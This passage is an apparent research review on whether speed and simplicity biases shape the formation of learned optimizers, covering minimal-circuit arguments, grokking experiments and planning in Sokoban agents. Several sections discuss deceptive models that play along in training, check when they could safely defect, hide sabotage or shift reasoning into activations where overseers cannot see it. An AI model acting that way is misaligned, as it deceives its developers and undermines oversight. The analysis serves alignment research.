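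Schmidhuber's original prior strongly favours the search. Taking 80 times as long divides the search's weight by 80, while the table's extra 3,600 bits divide its weight by at least 2³⁶⁰⁰. A preference for running time or depth alone favours the table, but Hubinger points out that such a preference generalizes badly. Suppose a model learns to predict balls bouncing in a box, and in training each ball collides only with its neighbours. The fastest model checks only neighbouring balls for collisions and fails once the balls mix. Getting a useful model therefore requires preferring both speed and simplicity, and whether that favours search depends on the weight given to each.

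### Christiano's question

In the 2018 post *Open question*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether minimal circuits are free of daemons. A minimal circuit is the smallest circuit that solves a problem to a given standard. The daemon Christiano had in mind is a predictor that pursues its own goal and predicts well only because it has worked out that good predictors survive. Under different conditions, it might instead make predictions that serve its goal.

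Christiano suspected that minimal circuits contain no daemons (unwanted learned optimizers). A daemon has to work out that it should predict well. A smaller circuit could predict well without this reasoning, and would have no means of deciding to stop. This is hard to prove because a daemon's circuit might be scrambled, as if by encryption, so that no efficient procedure could extract the smaller circuit from it.

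Even a proof would leave much of the worry about learned optimizers unresolved, because the smaller circuit omits the reasons for predicting well but keeps whatever machinery finds the predictions, and that machinery may be a search. Christiano also doubted that the question had much practical importance in itself, since almost all realistic learners have a strong simplicity bias, such as from weight sharing.

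### Hubinger's construction

Hubinger's reply, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), argues that a minimal circuit can be deceptive if solving its task involves learning. The construction goes as follows:

1. Take a collection of tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data", where each task comes with its own data.
2. Assume that the smallest circuit with an average score of at least B on the collection works by searching for a good model for the current task and then running it.
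3. Assume that for at least one task, the model this circuit finds is deceptive.
4. Merge the collection into one large task. Each episode starts in one of the original tasks, chosen at random, and stays there.
5. A circuit's expected score on the large task is its average score on the collection, so the smallest circuit that scores at least B is the same one as before. In some episodes, it runs a deceptive model.

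In symbols, with V for expected score, π for the circuit's policy and 𝒯 for the collection, the merging step relies on

$$V_{\text{large}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{T \in \mathcal{T}} V_T(\pi)$$

A minimal circuit could run a wasteful, deceptive model because the fastest search for a model need not return the fastest model. Suppose finding a simple model takes 1,000 gates and running it takes 200, while finding the fastest model takes 5,000 gates and running it takes 50. The circuit with the simple model needs 1,200 gates and the circuit with the fastest model needs 5,050, so the smallest circuit uses the simple one. Hubinger expects quick searches in general to return simple models, because these are the easiest to find, and expects the simplest models for hard tasks to be deceptive. A preference for speed in the outer training process would then become a preference for simplicity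 in the inner one.

A commenter noticed that the proof uses no property of deception. The merging step would still work if "deceptive" were replaced with any other description of behaviour. The proof's conclusion about deception therefore depends on the assumptions that the smallest circuit searches for models and that it sometimes finds a deceptive one.

Shah disputed the assumption that the circuit would search at all. People use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write a program that does it directly, but such a program would be faster than one that first had to learn. Requiring the fastest solution should remove the search for a policy, along with any other unnecessary computation, and leave a program that identifies its task and runs a hard-coded policy for it.

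Hubinger replied that stored answers take up gates, so for a large enough set of tasks, storing the answers takes more gates than learning. In the puzzle example, using 20-bit puzzles instead of ten-bit ones means the table needs over four million gates, while the search still needs about 830 if the checker stays the same size. Hubinger's own example was finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function, a bowl-shaped function with no misleading dips. For a large enough set of these functions, it is hard to see what would do better than something like gradient descent.

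Shah agreed that a lookup table would lose in such cases and that a minimal circuit differs from a fastest program, but still expected the best solution to be a set of very good heuristics that solve the problem directly. This is close to their disagreement about chess. The construction shows that deceptive minimal circuits follow from the assumptions, but it does not settle the disagreement because it does not show how many real tasks satisfy those assumptions.

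*Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?* (Carauleanu, 2021) suggests that if the loss penalizes running time, gradient descent would also modify the inner learning algorithm. In the example with 1,000 and 5,000 gates, this matters if the circuit uses the model it finds more than once. Each use needs another copy of the model's gates, so once there are 27 or more uses, the model with the fewest gates gives the smaller circuit. Hubinger's problem is therefore worst when a system learns something, uses it briefly and discards it.

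Christiano later called the construction a reasonably convincing negative answer, but thought it left open whether the search for minimal circuits can itself produce deception. In Hubinger's example, the deceptive model comes from an inner search that uses some other criterion. If searching for minimal circuits is safe, developers could try to get models to penalize circuit size in their own searches too. Suppose a human evaluator judges forecasts that a model makes by finding a smaller predictor that fits some data. An evaluator who understood why penalized searches are safer would rate forecasts from predictors found that way more highly, so training would push the model towards using such searches. Christiano was unsure whether this would work, but did not think the counterexample was a reason to give up on speed penalties.

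### What a deceiver has to compute

Real learners always have some simplicity bias, so in practice a preference for speed acts together with a preference for simplicity. The anonymous 2022 post compares three simplified programs under both preferences. An honest optimizer stores a goal close to the intended one and pursues it. A slow deceiver stores only a very simple goal, and in every episode it works out what the developers want and that it should play along. A fast deceiver stores both of these goals and a test for whether training is over, such as whether anyone has published the factors of a particular huge number.

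The fast deceiver loses to the honest optimizer on both counts, because it has more to store and an extra test to run. The slow deceiver has less to store than the honest optimizer but more to compute. Let g be the bits needed to store the intended goal, s the bits for the simple one, r the extra steps of reasoning and α the number of bits that one step is worth. The honest optimizer is then favoured over the slow deceiver if

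$$\alpha\, r > g - s$$

The post argues that storing a fact should usually take less computation than finding it by search, because a search considers several wrong candidates first. It cites chess engines as evidence. Programmers have found better heuristics for them over the years, and matching a few years of these improvements with computation alone would take an exponential increase in computing power.

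Carlsmith estimates how much extra reasoning a deceptive model does and how many parameters a simpler goal saves it. If a network has 1,000 layers and performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence, and deciding to play along with training takes ten of them, the model uses about 0.1% of its computation on that decision. The simpler goal saves at most about 0.0001% of the parameters, by Carlsmith's earlier estimate. Carlsmith concludes that the extra reasoning probably matters more than the simpler goal.

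That conclusion depends on treating a given percentage of computation as about as valuable as the same percentage of parameters. By the earlier figure, a simpler goal could save at most 50 bits, so ten steps of reasoning outweigh that full saving only if each step is worth more than five bits. Under Schmidhuber's prior, going from 10,000 steps to 10,010 adds a penalty of only about a thousandth of a bit, which the deceiver's simpler goal easily outweighs. Nobody has measured α for real training, though the post suggests researchers could study it by testing how long current models take to rederive facts they could have stored.

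Deciding to play along may also be the smallest part of a deceiver's extra computation. Carlsmith thinks a deceiver would have to keep checking whether it could safely defect, which would be difficult if developers regularly set traps. If it sabotaged its work in the meantime, it would also have to hide the sabotage. But Carlsmith warns that these differences in computation could be too small to matter compared with ordinary choices such as when to stop training.

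Hubinger raises a further problem in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. A model with memory could work out once that it should behave as training rewards, store that conclusion and look it up later with little computation. Carlsmith replies that a stored conclusion takes up space, as a stored goal does, and that training might keep the conclusion and discard the goal that led to it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that reasoning that training never exercises may degrade. The resulting model could directly pursue reward or its own selection, which would still make it an optimizer with an unintended objective.

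The anonymous post also reports a disagreement with Hubinger, who thinks real training would heavily disfavour a speed prior because it hurts performance. Hubinger's evidence is double descent. If smaller networks count as faster, the fastest network that fits the data is the smallest one, which puts it at the peak where error on new data is worst. The post argues that a moderate speed bias would do little harm and would let developers train on more episodes with the same budget. Hubinger's own post suggests avoiding the
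problem by measuring speed by depth. Networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well, so a penalty on depth might have little effect on performance. A commenter added that double descent experiments vary width and leave depth alone, so they provide little evidence about speed in that sense. Hubinger thought that more speed bias would probably improve safety but might make models less competitive.

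All three programs in the post are learned optimizers. The comparison is about which goals a speed bias favours once a model searches, and the post's author says it doesn't address misaligned optimizers in general. For example, a model trained to guard diamonds might learn to fool the cameras its developers use to check on it, without hiding any other goal.

### Whether training rewards speed

A standard network runs every layer on every input, even if it has computed the answer halfway through. The architecture therefore limits running time, but training does not reward a model for finishing sooner. Wasting layers hurts performance only on inputs hard enough to need all of them.

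Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, explains how a model could deceive without exceeding a limit on its running time per task. Suppose the limit is 100 steps, and a model faces one hard task that needs all 100 and three easy ones that need 20 each. A deceptive model could spend 30 extra steps on each easy task and stay within the limit. A penalty on average running time would disfavor it, because it would average 62.5 steps, compared with 40 for an honest model.

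Colognese describes two ways to impose such a penalty. Developers could attach output stages to a network's earlier layers and reward it for answering early, or let it run repeatedly on the same input and penalize it for each run. However, a model that was already deceptive could hold back part of the answer in the early layers to get more time. According to the 2022 survey, such methods probably would not be competitive, and rewarding early answers does not prevent deception from forming in the early layers.

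Recurrence and written reasoning both raise the limit on how much computation a network can do in sequence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares a network's immediate output to intuition and proposes adding a variable amount of time for generating explanations, arguments and proofs. A language model with 100 layers that writes out 10,000 tokens of reasoning can perform up to a million layers of computation in sequence. Carlsmith's ten steps would then be 0.001% of the total instead of 0.1%.

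Recent work suggests that reinforcement learning on written reasoning often rewards slow solutions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models may produce verbose reasoning because longer answers tend to get higher rewards. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) cites findings that such models overthink and that their reasoning keeps getting longer as training continues. If longer reasoning lets a model compare more options, then more of this training leaves more room for search, which gives some support to Premise 2. The extra length may also be padding, however.

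Developers do have a commercial reason to shorten the reasoning, since they pay for every token. The 2026 theory paper describes existing length penalties and limits as ad hoc, and proposes a training objective that measures how much the loss falls per unit of real time. Achille and Soatto also want to penalize time, because otherwise a powerful enough model could solve tasks by brute force and learn little. But they argue that the right balance between time and accuracy depends on the task and the user, so users should set it when they run the model. A model trained to work at many settings would have no single speed bias and would still need to be able to reason at length.

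Length penalties also apply only to tokens, not to computation inside the layers, so a model could lower its penalty by moving a few comparisons from its written reasoning into its activations, where developers would find them harder to see. It could also replace the comparisons with stored knowledge, as a speed prior is supposed to encourage. The survey mentions one way this can happen, long-to-short distillation, in which developers use a model that reasons at length to train one that answers more briefly. This extra round of training makes the resulting model faster.

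## What grokking shows about training time

Preferences for simplicity and speed affect which mechanism training favours, whereas Premise 2 is about how long a mechanism takes to form. The best-studied example of a mechanism forming slowly is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early, makes no visible progress for a long time, and then suddenly becomes accurate on data it has never seen. This seems to support the premise, because a developer who stopped training before the jump would never see the general solution at work.

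### The original finding

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables. One table listed the results of division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96, as hours do on a clock. Each number was shown to the network as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about it only from the equations it appeared in.

A network trained on half of the table got nearly all of the equations in that half right within 1,000 updates. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until about 100,000 updates, and took nearly a million to become as accurate there.

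A learner that sees fewer examples can need far more updates to generalize. For a table that combined permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries used for training, each percentage point of data removed raised the median number of updates needed by 40–50%. At that rate, cutting the training share from 30% to 25% would multiply the updates by five to eight. With much more data, accuracy on the training entries and on the unseen entries rose nearly together.

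### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a single-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and trained for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, with one update per epoch.

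The network had learned to add by rotating around a circle. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the angles of a and b using standard identities such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, it gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum, because the angle w(a + b − c) is then zero or a whole number of turns.

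With a single value of k, the right answer can score barely higher than its neighbours. When k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The network added up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If it weighted them equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. Interpretability researchers call a mechanism like this a circuit, a part of a trained network that carries out an identifiable computation. Christiano's question about minimal circuits uses the word in a different sense, for circuits made of logic gates.

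### Growth before the jump

After Nanda and colleagues worked out the finished algorithm, they looked for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies left in the output. This loss falls as the rotation circuit improves. They also measured the loss on the training pairs with only those five frequencies removed. This loss rises as the network shifts from memorized answers to the circuit.

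For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized the training pairs without using the five frequencies. The circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. The ordinary training and test losses stayed flat during this phase, but the two special measurements showed the network moving steadily from memorized answers to rotation. The test loss dropped suddenly only in the last phase, cleanup, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update, then removed what was left of the memorized solution.

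The jump in test accuracy therefore came after the general circuit had formed. If a developer stopped training at epoch 9,000 to keep the network from learning the algorithm, the network would fail on new pairs but would already contain most of the circuit.

### Why the general circuit wins

In grokking, training replaces a solution even though it already answers every training question correctly. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute this to weight decay, which acts as an L2 penalty on the weights. Once every training answer is right, the network can still lower the prediction loss by becoming more confident, but this takes larger weights, which raise the penalty. A circuit is more efficient in this sense if it produces the same confidence with less weight, whatever data or computation it needs. Training slowly shifts weight from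 the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one.

For grokking to occur, the general circuit has to be more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of two artificial circuits. When they made the general circuit less efficient, the network never generalized. When they made both circuits equally quick to learn, it generalized without delay.

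Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorizing circuit needs more weight for each example it stores, while the general circuit handles new examples with no added weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorizing takes one unit of weight per example and the general circuit takes 2,000 units. The general circuit is then more efficient above 2,000 examples, a threshold Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. An architecture that halved the weight of the general circuit would lower the threshold to 1,000. With 1,500 examples, the original network would end up memorizing, while the network with the better bias would end up with the general algorithm.

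Varma and colleagues tested four predictions of their account. The first was that memorizing requires larger weights as the dataset grows, but generalizing does not. They trained networks on random labels, so that the networks could only memorize, and found that these networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence when there were more examples. In networks that relied on the rotation algorithm, dataset size did not affect how large the weights had to be.

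"Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency" also tested two predictions about ungrokking, in which a network trained on all the input pairs until it generalizes perfectly loses that ability when training continues on only a small subset. As predicted, test accuracy fell sharply below a certain subset size, from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The strength of the weight decay did not affect this threshold, also as predicted, because weight decay penalizes the memorizing and generalizing circuits alike. Ungrokking is awkward for Premise 2 because it shows that additional training can also remove a general algorithm.

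The last prediction was that near the critical size, both circuits might end up contributing to the output, so the network would generalize only partly. This was harder to show. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six clearly ended in partial generalization, one of them with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

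These results support the theory, but it can't be complete, because grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay, as it did in the million-update run by Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar preference. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that rounding errors can stop a very confident network from learning. Networks that used a more stable way of turning scores into probabilities grokked on several common tasks without weight decay, and without the usual rapid fall in the size of their weights.

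Where weight decay does drive the change, the length of the delay follows a fairly simple pattern. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives that, up to constant factors,

$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \sim \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{\|\theta_{\text{mem}}\|^2}{\|\theta_{\text{post}}\|^2}$$

The left side is the time between memorizing and generalizing, γ is the rate at which weight decay shrinks the weights, and the fraction compares the size of the weights before and after grokking. In tests, the law predicted the delay from the moment of memorization with an average error of about 35%. It also implies no delay if the memorizing solution never has larger weights than the general one.

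### Ways to shorten the delay

Researchers have shortened the delay in several ways, many of which control the size of the weights in some way. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced grokking to weight size. They could produce it on images, language and molecules, where it does not normally appear, and eliminate it on algorithmic tasks.

In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) changed the architecture to a "spherical" network, which rescales its internal activations to length one after every operation, so they can carry information only in their direction. The rows of output weights also have a fixed length. The table gives the average number of epochs, over ten runs each, before networks generalized on addition modulo 113.

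| Network | Step size 0.0001 | Step size 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with layer normalization | 54,160 | 7,800 |
| Spherical, with weight decay | 2,400 | 1,560 |
| Spherical, no weight decay | 2,480 | 820 |
| Spherical, no weight decay, some sines and cosines supplied at the start | 2,100 | 711 |

At the smaller step size, the spherical design made the network generalize more than 20 times sooner. But larger steps alone also let the standard network generalize in a seventh of the time. In a separate experiment, Yildirim forced the standard network to attend equally to every input symbol, which suits addition because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. Training and test accuracy then rose together from the start.

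The spherical design combines several changes. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) separated them in 960 runs. In four comparisons with weight decay, networks that rescaled their activations generalized 8 to 37 times sooner than otherwise identical networks. In the comparison with the largest difference, the average fell from 24,680 epochs to 660. Rescaling alone was not enough, because no network with neither weight decay nor fixed-length output weights generalized within 50,000 epochs, even with rescaling. Several designs without rescaling also generalized, but more slowly. The experiments could not separate the effect of the spherical shape from that of the size of the signal reaching the output.

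*Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) penalizes large activations, a softer constraint than fixing their length. The penalty sped up grokking by up to six times in several kinds of network, including a language-model architecture with ten million parameters.

Another approach is to give the network a better representation of its inputs. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, tried four ways of encoding the numbers for modular addition. With arbitrary symbols, or with encodings from an OpenAI text model, the network still generalized only after a delay. With sines and cosines, it memorized the training pairs and generalized perfectly at the same time.

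Since developers seldom know the right encoding in advance, Xu and colleagues also trained a small, weak network on the task and used its encoding to initialize a larger one. This nearly removed the delay in the larger network. On one artificial task, however, the weak network had a sudden transition near epoch 100, so part of the delay had moved to the smaller network. Premise 4 rules out this kind of transfer.

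The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects how long networks take to generalize. *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (2025) reports that networks trained with the Muon optimizer generalized after about 103 epochs on average, compared with 153 for AdamW, the usual choice. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, traced the gain to a step that gives each update equal strength in every direction of a weight matrix. An approximate version of that step, which needs less compute, reached 95% accuracy even sooner, but in six of eight runs the accuracy later collapsed to lows of 23–38%.

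The spherical design was also less reliable than the baseline. In two-layer networks, Hampton and colleagues found that the complete design, including the supplied sines and cosines, passed 95% accuracy far earlier than the baseline. But only 20 of its 25 runs were still above that level after 50,000 epochs, compared with 23 of 25 for the baseline. At the reported depths of ten or more layers, the complete design failed in every run, while baseline networks continued to generalize.

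It also failed on some tasks. Yildirim trained spherical networks to combine permutations of five objects, a task where order matters and known solutions are not built on circles. None of the 20 runs generalized within 100,000 epochs, although most standard networks did. The Occam bound describes this tradeoff, in which a bias that helps on one task hurts performance on another.

### Whether the faster learner ends with the same circuit

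Yildirim tested directly for the rotation algorithm. Keeping only the five strongest frequencies in the output preserved more than 99% accuracy in both standard and spherical networks. The circular structure was at least as clear in spherical networks without weight decay as in standard ones. The best frequency explained up to 63% of the variation in one layer's activity in these spherical networks, compared with 54% in the standard ones. In spherical networks with weight decay, the structure was more fragmented, and the best frequency explained at most 29%.

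*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a milder change, the position of the normalization step in the network. The positions that led to earlier generalization also led to earlier periodic structure in the embeddings. So networks with the better architectures seem to learn the usual circuit sooner rather than generalize without it.

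*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) compared training rules on addition modulo 31. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same kind of rotation algorithm, but the circuits differed in size. Under standard training, the circuit used the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, and test accuracy was 99.8%. When each neuron received an equally strong learning signal, the circuit used the equivalent of 254 neurons, and test accuracy was 97.6%.

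Circuit size affected how quickly the networks learned a new task. A network with the smaller circuit learned subtraction in 640 epochs, while one with the larger circuit took 1,540, slightly longer than a network starting from scratch. Much of the difference came from neurons that the smaller circuit barely used, which were available for the new task. Two networks that use the same algorithm with similar accuracy can therefore respond quite differently to further training.

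Wang found a larger difference, though with a coarse measure. Networks trained with Muon had smaller weights and spread their number encodings over many frequencies, while those trained with AdamW used only a few. Sager and colleagues also tested Muon, in a different kind of network, and still found the rotation algorithm and a small circuit. According to their summary, *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) likewise found that networks learn the same features whether they grok or generalize without delay, but encode them with different efficiency.

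### Delayed generalization in language models

Developers usually train language models on each text about once, rather than many times on a fixed dataset. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a comparable delay in OLMoE, an open model with seven billion parameters. They took ten checkpoints from its training, counted a text as memorized once its loss became low and stayed low, and paired groups of these texts with similar benchmark questions.

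Performance on the questions improved only after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off. This happened at different times for different groups of data, and the delay tended to be longer for groups that the model memorized later. OLMoE sends each piece of text through a selection of smaller subnetworks, and its routes for different texts became more alike after the loss had levelled off. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was replacing text-specific processing with shared processing.

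The evidence is weaker than for modular addition. The researchers grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so each group's accuracy was bound to rise at about that point. The lengths of the delays are more informative, but they depend on how well the texts and questions match. Ten checkpoints also give only a rough timeline.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, used pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. They classed a pair as seen if the phrase carrying the contrast had appeared in the training text, and as unseen otherwise. For all five grammatical phenomena they studied, generalization to unseen phrases came late.

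If general mechanisms form at different times for different parts of the data, a developer cannot choose one stopping point that comes before all of them.

### Two readings

Within a single grokking run, the general algorithm appears late, which fits the reading that long training produces such algorithms and stopping early avoids them. But a modular-addition network that has only memorized its training pairs fails on new ones, so stopping early also prevents the network from learning the skill. The argument for better inductive biases compares models of equal skill, so this effect doesn't support it.

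On the other reading, a learner with a better bias reaches the same algorithm with less training. The evidence for this reading is better, because the experiments changed the learner, kept the task fixed and in several cases examined what the model had learned. In Yildirim's experiments, changing the architecture to suit the task cut the average time to generalize from 54,160 epochs to 711, and the models learned the rotation algorithm at both extremes.

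Some of this result is unsurprising, because a network that starts with sines and cosines already has part of the answer. The results for rescaled activations and equal attention are more informative, because those changes don't specify any frequencies. The circuits also differ in size, so "the same product" describes the algorithm but not everything about the network.

A defender of Premise 2 could argue that the amount of data still matters, because the theory implies that a network trained on less than the critical dataset size ends up memorizing however long it trains. This is true for a given architecture, but a bias that lets the general circuit work with smaller weights also lowers the critical size, so the learner reaches the general algorithm with less data.

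### An algorithm without a search

The modular-addition circuit is an algorithm that scores all 113 answers with one fixed formula. It does not search or predict the consequences of choosing any answer, and it has no learned objective. So grokking can show that a general mechanism may form quickly or slowly depending on the learner, but not how quickly search forms or whether it forms at all.

In modular addition, the alternative to the general algorithm is a set of memorized answers. These are useless on new pairs, so a network has to stop relying on them to become skilled. In chess, stored heuristics still work in new positions, so a bias that speeds up learning might produce better heuristics and leave less need for look-ahead. Nothing equivalent could happen in the grokking experiments.

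Varma and colleagues explain that the sharp transition in grokking depends on there being two clearly separate kinds of circuit, with nothing in between. They expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits that differ widely in efficiency and learning speed. A search whose parts are useful separately, as they may be in chess, could therefore develop without a sudden change in performance.

This growth would be hard to detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could track the rotation circuit because they already knew its five frequencies, but nobody has a comparably complete description of Leela's look-ahead.

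Solving mazes is closer to a search task. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) reports grokking-like transitions in transformers with fewer than ten million parameters, whose ability to solve new mazes improved rapidly at some point in training. The sudden gain could mean that the network had begun to compare routes, or that it had learned a rule that works without comparing them.

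## When planning and learning algorithms appear during training

To test Premise 2, researchers need copies of a planning network saved at many points in training. The Leela studies did not examine such copies, but researchers have them for agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers have also tracked in-context learning, in which a trained model picks up a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights. In this case training produced a learning algorithm instead of a planner, but we can still ask whether less training would have kept it from forming.

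### The Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The usual reward is 1 point for each box that reaches a target and 10 for finishing the level, with a penalty of 0.1 for every step.

The best-studied agent is a recurrent network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them from the numbers for nearby squares. The standard version has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. The network can therefore do nine layers of computation in sequence per move, and it carries its memory over to the next move.

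The designers gave the network no search procedure and no model of the game's rules. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. Even so, Guez and colleagues found that the trained network solved more levels when they made it stand still for a few steps at the start. These "thinking steps" give the network extra ticks of computation before it moves. The extra ticks would help a network that was planning, but the improvement alone did not prove that this network was doing so.

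### Reading and changing the agent's plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. They trained a DRC agent for 250 million transitions (individual moves), and it then solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They then trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it, if either ever happened.

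Each main probe read only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer, so it could do little computation of its own. In layer 2, the probes scored at least 0.91 out of 1 for every direction a box could take, on a measure that penalises both missed moves and false alarms. Probes that read a single square of the raw board scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

Together, the predictions for all the squares form routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow with each tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. Some early routes are impossible, for instance because the agent could never get behind the box to push it, and longer routes replace them a few ticks later. In other levels, two routes at first lead to the same target, and then one switches to a free target.

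To test whether these plans control the agent's behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In layer 3, this led the agent to take the long route in 98.8% of cases and to push the box along the long route in 80.6%. Random patterns of similar size had the same effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

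Another set of levels had a box and a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels with two-square corridors without any thinking steps, but it needed three thinking steps to do as well with 14-square corridors. This result is consistent with the plan spreading back from the far end a little at a time, and the agent avoiding blocking the corridor only once the plan reaches the entrance.

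Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found similar plans in a DRC network trained for much longer, about two billion steps. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the plan was harder on difficult standard levels than on purpose-built ones. Attempts to redirect a box worked 49.3% of the time on average. In 82.5% of cases, at least one alternative direction worked without obviously trapping the box.

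Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles start within the first five steps of a level. The plan's accuracy rises by 0.96 percentage points per step during a circle, compared with 0.60 at similar moments when the agent isn't circling. When they made the agent stand still for six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. Training probably rewarded circling because it gave the network time to finish its plan.

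### Whether the agent searches

A network that forms a plan is searching only if it also compares alternatives. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search. They could not find separate values for competing plans, and the number of thinking steps the agent needed for a level did not match the amount of work a standard search program needs.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the planning process in the network's weights and reached a different conclusion. The plan sits in particular channels, where a channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer keeps for each square. One channel, for example, is active on squares from which a box will move right. The process works roughly as follows:

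1. Filters that detect boxes, targets and the agent activate a few squares next to them.
2. Other filters extend each active path by a square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and turn a corner if the way ahead is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same filters carry back along the path. This erases its last few steps and lets another route develop.
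4. If two routes would push the same box in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger remains.

In a level with two equally good routes, the researchers cut the connections between the channels for "down" and "right". Both routes then stayed active, which confirms that the network uses these connections to choose between them. The researchers also erased the information that the network's 59 path channels carried from one step to the next, and the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Four more networks with different random starting weights developed similar path channels and filters, so the algorithm is not specific to one training run.

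Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) conclude that the agent is a learned optimizer. It forms candidate routes, tests them against the layout of the board and chooses between them. Its objective is harder to identify. The agent prefers short routes mainly because they connect a box to its target in fewer ticks and so become established first, not because the network scores routes by length. If an optimizer must explicitly represent its objective, as Hubinger and colleagues require, the agent is a borderline case. For Premise 2, it matters more that ordinary training produced mechanisms for generating and comparing plans.

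### How early planning appears

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million transitions for the first 50 million. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent could solve when given five thinking steps. Probe accuracy and the benefit from thinking steps rose together. The plan representations largely emerged at the start of training, and the ability to refine a plan during thinking steps also appeared early. The representations became only slightly more accurate over the remaining 200 million transitions.

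Part of the early rise in the probes' accuracy may come from the agent's moves becoming less random. The probes predict the agent's own future moves, and early in training the agent moves almost at random, so its moves would be hard to predict whatever the network contained. The benefit from thinking steps is better evidence of planning, because standing still should not help an agent that cannot use the extra ticks.

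In the two-billion-step training run, Taufeeque and colleagues measured how much eight thinking steps improved the solve rate at different points in training. Most of the improvement had appeared within 70 million steps, or 3.5% of the run. It grew slightly until 200 million steps, then levelled off on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones.

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that forced pauses came to help less on medium levels because the agent got better at pausing when a level required it. Another possible explanation is that heuristics were replacing planning, as in the earlier comparison with a child who comes to recognise the solutions to familiar puzzles. At the end of training, six thinking steps still raised the solve rate on medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%.

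One training run was eight times as long as the other, yet planning appeared within tens of millions of steps in both. Cutting the longer run to the length of the shorter one would probably still have produced a planner, but it would have considerably reduced skill, as the solve rates without thinking steps show. The table also includes a ResNet, a feedforward network with no memory between moves.

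| Training steps | DRC, ordinary levels | DRC, medium levels | ResNet, ordinary levels | ResNet, medium levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% | 87.8% | 18.6% |
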